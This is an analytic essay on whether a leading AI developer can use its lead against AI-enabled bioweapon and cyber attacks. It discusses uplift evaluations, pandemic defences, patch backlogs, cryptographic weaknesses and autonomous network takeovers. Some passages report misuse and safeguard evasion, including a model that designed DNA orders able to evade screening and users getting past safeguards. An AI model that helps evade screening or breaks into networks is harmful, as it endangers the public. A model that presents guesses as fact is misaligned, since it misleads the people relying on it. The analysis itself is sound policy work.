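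The model's mistakes matter as much as its scores. It presented guesses as figures, got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or so, and dismissed real obstacles until users challenged it. Users who knew the subject caught these errors while others carried them forward, so the errors protect the public from novices but offer little protection from experts. In June, Anthropic had judged that an earlier version, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards.

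These verdicts depend heavily on the judgement of a few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that none of the test teams' reports for the newer Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for a weaker model. Mowshowitz accepts the verdict but doubts that this kind of test would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

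Other developers have published less. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans using either Reflection's new model or the open-weight Kimi K3. The trial had no laboratory stage, and one outlier distorted the results. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

### Racing an epidemic

If some attackers will eventually have the skill, the leader's safety depends on how fast it can respond. Suppose cases double every three days, roughly as Covid-19 cases did in several countries in March 2020. After *t* days, the number of cases has grown by a factor of

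2^(*t*/3)

If infections double every three days, they grow 128-fold in 21 days and about a million-fold in 60. If doctors notice the outbreak when 100 people are infected, there will be 12,800 cases by the time a 21-day response takes effect, and about 105 million by the time a 60-day response does. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home or become immune, so the larger figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

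Every three days saved halves the number of cases, whichever delay the AI leader shortens. Noticing an outbreak at 10 cases instead of 1,000, for example, saves about 20 days. The leader needs to know which delays more intelligence can shorten. The Covid-19 vaccines are a useful guide, because the world was trying as hard as it could to develop them quickly.

| Step | Time for Covid-19 | What mostly sets the time |
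|---|---|---|
| Identify the virus | About a month from the first known cases to a published genome | Doctors' reports, sampling, and officials' willingness to share |
| Design a vaccine | Two days at the American company Moderna | Thinking |
| Make the first doses and start a trial | About nine weeks | Production and safety checks |
| Show that a vaccine works and approve it | About eight and a half months | Waiting for volunteers to become immune and meet the virus |
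| Give one dose to half the world | About eleven months | Factories, transport, money and politics |

A superintelligent vaccine designer would have saved two days out of nearly two years. AI could also help with other steps, for example by spotting an unusual cluster of illness sooner or planning a factory better. But much of the time in trials is spent waiting, and a government that wants to wait less has to accept weaker evidence or let volunteers be deliberately infected. Governments could have done either in 2020 without AI. Better predictions of which vaccines are safe might make the choice easier, but only a trial can show whether the predictions are right.

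CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a new vaccine within 100 days, much faster than in 2020. But an epidemic that doubles every three days could double 33 times in 100 days, growing from one person to more than eight billion. A 21-day vaccine is even harder to imagine. The body needs about two weeks to build immunity after a dose, leaving one week to design, test, make and deliver the vaccine. The leader would have to slow the epidemic by other means while it waited for a vaccine.

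### Defences that are already in place

Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a cure for an engineered pathogen would take longer to develop than the pathogen itself, and the pathogen would keep spreading in the meantime. They note that many viruses still have no cure. This is a strong argument against relying on cures, but it doesn't apply to air filters installed before an attack.

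Such defences can end an epidemic without stopping every infection, because an epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each case infects three others and cases double every three days. If 60 per cent of infections happen in shared buildings, and clean air prevents 70 per cent of those, each case infects 1.74 others. Cases then double about every six days, and 60 days of growth multiplies them by about a thousand instead of a million. If respirators and staying at home prevent half of the remaining infections, each case infects 0.87 others, and the epidemic dies out without a vaccine.

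The equipment for this exists, but few places have enough of it:

- Respirators. A standard disposable N95 mask filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles, though a poor fit lets in much more. Reusable ones last longer and cost a few tens of dollars. In early 2020 American officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic.
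- Clean air. In a room-sized test chamber, British researchers found in 2022 that lamps producing a type of ultraviolet light called far-UVC removed up to 98 per cent of airborne bacteria. This was equivalent to changing the air 184 times an hour, while hospital isolation rooms aim for about 12. Hardly any buildings have the lamps, and there is little evidence yet on how much they reduce illness in ordinary use.
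- Early detection. Sequencing machines can read all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or a nasal swab, so they can find a virus that nobody was looking for. The United States has tested arriving air travellers since 2021 and aircraft wastewater since 2022. Most sewage monitoring elsewhere looks only for viruses that scientists already know, because any one virus makes up a tiny part of a sample and finding a new one takes a lot of sequencing.

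Intelligence can make these defences cheaper and improve detection, but someone still has to make and install the equipment, so Buterin's reply to the "AI 2027" scenario relies on filters and lamps installed before the attack. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, also wants governments to build layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons have been shown to work, now that scientists have used AI to produce new viruses. The virus in the case that Bengio and colleagues describe infected bacteria, not people.

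If the filters, lamps and respirators cost $200 per person, protecting 8 billion people would cost $1.6 trillion. If an attack costs $100,000, the defender spends $16 million for every dollar the attacker spends. But apart from maintenance, the defender doesn't have to pay again for each attack, as it does with interceptors. The same equipment would protect people from the next attack, natural pandemics and winter flu. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion through 2024. Paying once for protection against every later attack resembles saturation in the model of the ten-place front.

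Both sides of the dispute can be right because the attacker's advantage depends on how well the world has prepared. The advantage is large if the search for a cure starts only after the attack, but it may disappear if indoor air is already clean and supplies are stockpiled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that finds biology currently favours the attacker, and also suggests that cleaner indoor air and broad antiviral drugs could reduce the risk. An AI lead doesn't provide these defences on its own. The leader would have to pay for them years in advance, including abroad if it wanted to prevent deaths there. Clean air in public buildings would also do little to prevent infections in people's homes, or diseases that don't spread through the air.

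### Mirror bacteria

Defences like these have limits, and mirror bacteria are the extreme case. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and nearly all living things use the same forms for their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might hardly respond to it, because they recognise germs largely by molecular shape. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either.

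Nobody has made a mirror cell, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they would be very difficult to create. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, warned of the danger in the journal *Science* and asked researchers to stop unless someone showed that the work was safe. They thought making one was at least ten years away.

Some defences would still work. A filter catches particles by their size, and ultraviolet light and bleach damage a molecule and its mirror image equally. People might survive for a time in buildings with clean air. But filters can't protect forests or wheat fields, and mirror bacteria might spread through soil, crops and wild animals. Even a leader a century ahead might be unable to reverse that spread. There may be no threshold lead for defence against this threat, which makes it a good candidate for what Bostrom calls a black ball.

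Mirror bacteria would be easier to preempt than ordinary pathogens. Very few laboratories could attempt to make them, the work would take years, and most of the people capable of it have asked for it to stop. But better AI might shorten a ten-year project to two years, first for the leader and then for everyone who catches up. The leader would be safer using its lead to enforce the ban than to find out whether mirror bacteria are as dangerous as they seem.

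### What preemption could do alone

If defences aren't ready, the leader has to stop attacks before they happen. Even if it can't find the attackers to bomb them, it can try to deny them what they need. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced AI chips, protecting model weights from theft, and making AI companies detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA synthesis companies check orders against lists of known pathogens. The controls would have to cover models, materials and laboratories.

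A leading company can control its models best while people have to use its own service, because it can then watch for misuse as well as refuse to help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that all five biological cases involved scientists whose research could have supported weapons development. These people had skill, but their intent is much harder to judge from a chat log.

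These controls have a mixed record. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Stricter filters also hinder honest researchers. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology. Anthropic now offers a less restricted version of its best model to biomedical organisations it has approved.

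Better filters can't help once the same ability exists in a model that anyone can download. The best open-weight models are about three months behind on general ability, and users can remove their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. The leader can therefore delay access by keeping its own models closed, but the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to build defences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends restricting broad access to abilities that favour attackers while building up public health and other protections in case prevention fails.

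Controlling materials is a better way to intervene, because a downloaded model can't supply the materials its advice calls for. Many large DNA manufacturers already screen their customers' orders, but an attacker can go to the least careful supplier, and Gounder lists screening among the gaps in American safeguards that Anthropic's cases exposed. AI may also help people evade screening. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design orders that would escape screening and still work, the model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Automated laboratories could become another checkpoint, since their owners can refuse customers, but they could also let customers work without the practical skill whose absence held Aum back.

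Several imperfect controls can together provide strong protection. If controls on models, materials and laboratories each stopped nine plots out of ten independently, only one plot in 1,000 would get past all three. With 50 serious plots, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 5 per cent. If AI raised the number of plots to 1,000, the chance would be 63 per cent. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a trained virologist with a job in a good laboratory already has the knowledge, materials and equipment, and would pass all three checks. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters to a scientist with this kind of access.

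State programmes can also evade most of these controls, since a government has its own scientists, suppliers and laboratories. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports a policy analysis that distinguishes lone attackers, who may fail for lack of information or materials, from states, which mostly have to be deterred. Deterrence is more promising against a state than against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, because a government has a country to lose, but the leader would first have to determine that the outbreak was an attack and who was responsible.

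## Cyber defence by the leading AI developers

Defending software is mostly intellectual work, and a finished fix is trivial to copy, whereas defending people against a pathogen takes filters, vaccines and factories, which a better AI model can't supply by itself. Cybersecurity is also the only field where AI developers have had a real lead in a dangerous ability and have tried to use it to protect others before the ability spread.

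### Who got the model

From 7 April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The programme's founding members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports the free operating system that runs much of the internet.

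Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Several were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need AI tools for cyber defence, at least a thousand times as many as had them.

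Anthropic widened access in August, when it began using a newer model, Mythos 5, to scan business customers' code, and promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that customers receive the model's findings but can't use the model directly. This is a sensible compromise, because a list of flaws in a company's own code is little help in attacking anyone else. OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

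So the leaders did try to protect others, though they chose whom to protect first.

### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

Outsiders can't see most of companies' repairs to their own products. They can see more of the repairs to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

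| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the AI found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. At their pace, the maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

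Anthropic found in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 it had reported by then. The average presumably leaves out unfixed flaws, so the true delay is longer.

The security company VulnCheck is even more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, explains that the 217 are entries Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

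VulnCheck's doubts about how many of the reports matter are better supported. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used on huge numbers of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they checked, but Anthropic sent about 3,200 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. Some reports in the backlog therefore do not matter, but maintainers still have to spend time identifying them.

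It is hard to say how much harm the programme has prevented. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found, and knew of attackers using only two of them. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them.

### Why fixing is slower than finding

After someone finds a software flaw, it has to be confirmed and reported to the maintainers, who have to write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else and release it. Every user then has to install the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but most of the later steps still happen at human speed. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and some maintainers have asked it to report flaws more slowly because they need more time to write fixes.

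The delay depends heavily on who owns the code. In three weeks, companies used another Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers fixed in the first seven months of Glasswing. The flaws the companies fixed may have been less serious, but Anthropic says the companies were faster because they were mostly fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

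A software patch protects only the people who install it. Suppose a program runs on 10 million machines and half of the remaining owners install the patch each month. After ten months, nearly 10,000 machines are still vulnerable, and an attacker may need only one of them. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of NHS hospital trusts in England.

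Some systems are slow to update because they control something physical. A power station or a factory may have to shut down first. In 2017 a security update for about 465,000 American pacemakers required each patient to visit a clinic. Other devices can't be updated at all, sometimes because the maker has gone out of business or never built a way to change the software. In 2019 a researcher revealed a flaw in start-up code that Apple had etched into the chips of every iPhone it launched from 2011 to 2017. No update can remove the flaw, so those phones will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

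Owners can still reduce the danger, for example by disconnecting an old machine from the internet or watching it closely. But unlike a one-time repair, guarding a machine costs money every year.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted about three weeks. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 71.4 per cent of the institute's hardest hacking tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Today. The scores are so close that the models were probably about equally good.

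The developers' lead over users of downloadable models lasted longer. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. They also cost less to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

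In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, but a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was out by August. In late August, when some attackers could already download it, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). On 8 September VulnCheck counted 202 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger.

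The institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is slightly faster than for tasks in general, so a four-month lead gives only a slightly bigger advantage in hacking than in other tasks. However, newer models have improved faster than the estimate.

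### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack unaided. It builds a simulated company network, gives the model a foothold inside and sees whether it can take over the rest. One of these simulations has 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Result |
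|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Small and weakly defended | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Small and weakly defended | Stalled partway |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened, with no planted way in | No success |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hardened, with no planted way in | Success in every completed run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened, with no planted way in | Success in all 12 runs |

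AI models became much better at breaking into networks between April and December. AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a network whose designers had planted flaws for the model to find. In the later test, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, the two Astra models found ways in that the designers had not intended. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time, so a network that is safe from one model may be vulnerable to its successor.

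For these tests, the institute switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the ordinary versions. No security team was watching either network, and a real company might have noticed the intruder within those five hours and cut it off. In April the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and in December a setup error gave them a head start.

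The results are good evidence about attacks on a network that nobody is actively defending, but they can't show how much AI helps defence, because the defenders had no AI. In effect, the tests gave the attacker a very large AI lead. A test of the leader's position would let Astra examine the network first, give the designers time to fix what it found, and then have another copy of Astra or an older model attack. The institute said in April that it planned to test models against active monitoring and live responses.

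In a two-week exercise, AI Security Institute staff used several leading models to look for faults in a test copy of their research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. This shows that defenders can use the models' abilities too, but we can't tell from the number of faults found how many remained.

### Which side gains from AI

Before Mythos, CNAS argued that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, but that this could change. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives three reasons:

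- The most powerful AI is expensive to run. If a thorough check costs $100 per system, a company with 50,000 systems must pay $5 million to check them all, while an attacker can pick 50 of them for $5,000.
- AI could carry out entire attacks without people. Attacks on Ukraine's computers played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion, partly because sophisticated ones need months of planning. Faster attacks would be more useful in war and leave people less time to calm a crisis.
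- AI makes mistakes, and these cost defenders more. A hospital can't accept a security program that sometimes shuts down the wrong machine, but a criminal may not care.

The cost argument is weakest for software that many people share. If Mozilla pays once to find and fix a flaw in Firefox, every user can have the repair, so the cost per user is tiny. The argument is much stronger for each organisation's own network setup, because fixing one hospital's settings doesn't protect other hospitals. The December tests support part of the argument about automation, at least where nobody is monitoring.

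*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Attackers choose whom to attack and when, and may need to succeed only once, while defenders design the networks, can watch what happens inside them and can prepare backups. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer to which side it favours. Estimates of an attack's cost differ by a factor of up to a million, so a single cost ratio for all cyberattacks is almost meaningless.

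A lead in AI affects some of these advantages more than others. It could help a hospital notice an intruder sooner, but it would do little to speed up a committee's decision about when to take the patient records system offline for repairs. Lohn also treats access to AI separately from how capable the AI is. Anthropic's restricted release was an attempt to control access, and it could work only until others had comparable models.

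CSET, where Lohn works, thinks that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. The open-source backlog suggests that many defenders aren't keeping up yet.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 2 December 2026 the US government warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

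This is a clear case of a leader discovering a danger first and withholding it. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published improved attacks on two cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that those findings didn't affect any system in use. The company seems to publish such work only when it is harmless.

Withholding the findings gives defenders more time but doesn't fix the weaknesses. That requires switching to "post-quantum" cryptography, which uses different mathematics and which governments were already promoting as protection against future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years on their own switch, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If two of the world's most capable AI companies need at least several months, most hospitals and local governments will probably need much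 longer. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, if the weaknesses turn out to make them readable.

The companies cite Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. She argued that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies' own experience supports this, since two of them found weaknesses separately within a few months. A third could do the same, and somebody may have found them earlier and kept quiet.

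The companies don't name the affected methods, so outsiders can't tell which systems to move first, although naming them would also tell attackers where to look. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the statement leaves open whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures is affected. No company can update bitcoin for its users, so they would have to agree on a change. The official warnings were also confusing. Three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, one of the three, separately described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off.

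The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old ones. AI can test the replacements before everyone depends on them. But the timing is lucky, and a leader can't count on a replacement being ready whenever its AI finds a weakness.

### What this suggests about the claim

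Software may be the strongest case for the claim that a large enough lead makes the offense–defense balance irrelevant. The leader's AI can do much of the work without factories or clinical trials. Developers can check code before they release it. A correct patch removes a flaw permanently, and everyone can get a copy for free. AI can also help rewrite old programs in languages that prevent a family of common errors, which could bring defenders closer to saturation.

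Even so, a lead of about four months was far too short to protect everyone. At the present rate, maintainers would need about 45 months to fix the flaws Anthropic has already reported. If AI made checking, repairing and testing ten times as fast, they would need about four and a half months, which is close to Anthropic's lead. A larger lead could therefore make a great difference if the leader used it to speed up repairs as well as searches. Finding more flaws without fixing them could make matters worse, because an attacker with a similar model may find the same ones. VulnCheck reported earlier that other people had sometimes fixed flaws before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that searches overlap.

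The benefits so far have gone mainly to organisations that own their code and can update it quickly, such as Mozilla and the big technology companies. A small water company with old equipment is in a much weaker position, even if Anthropic has scanned the software it uses. A leader could therefore make its own systems very secure while people who depend on old ones remain exposed. To protect them, it would have to replace equipment in places it doesn't control, which takes money, permission and time as well as better AI.
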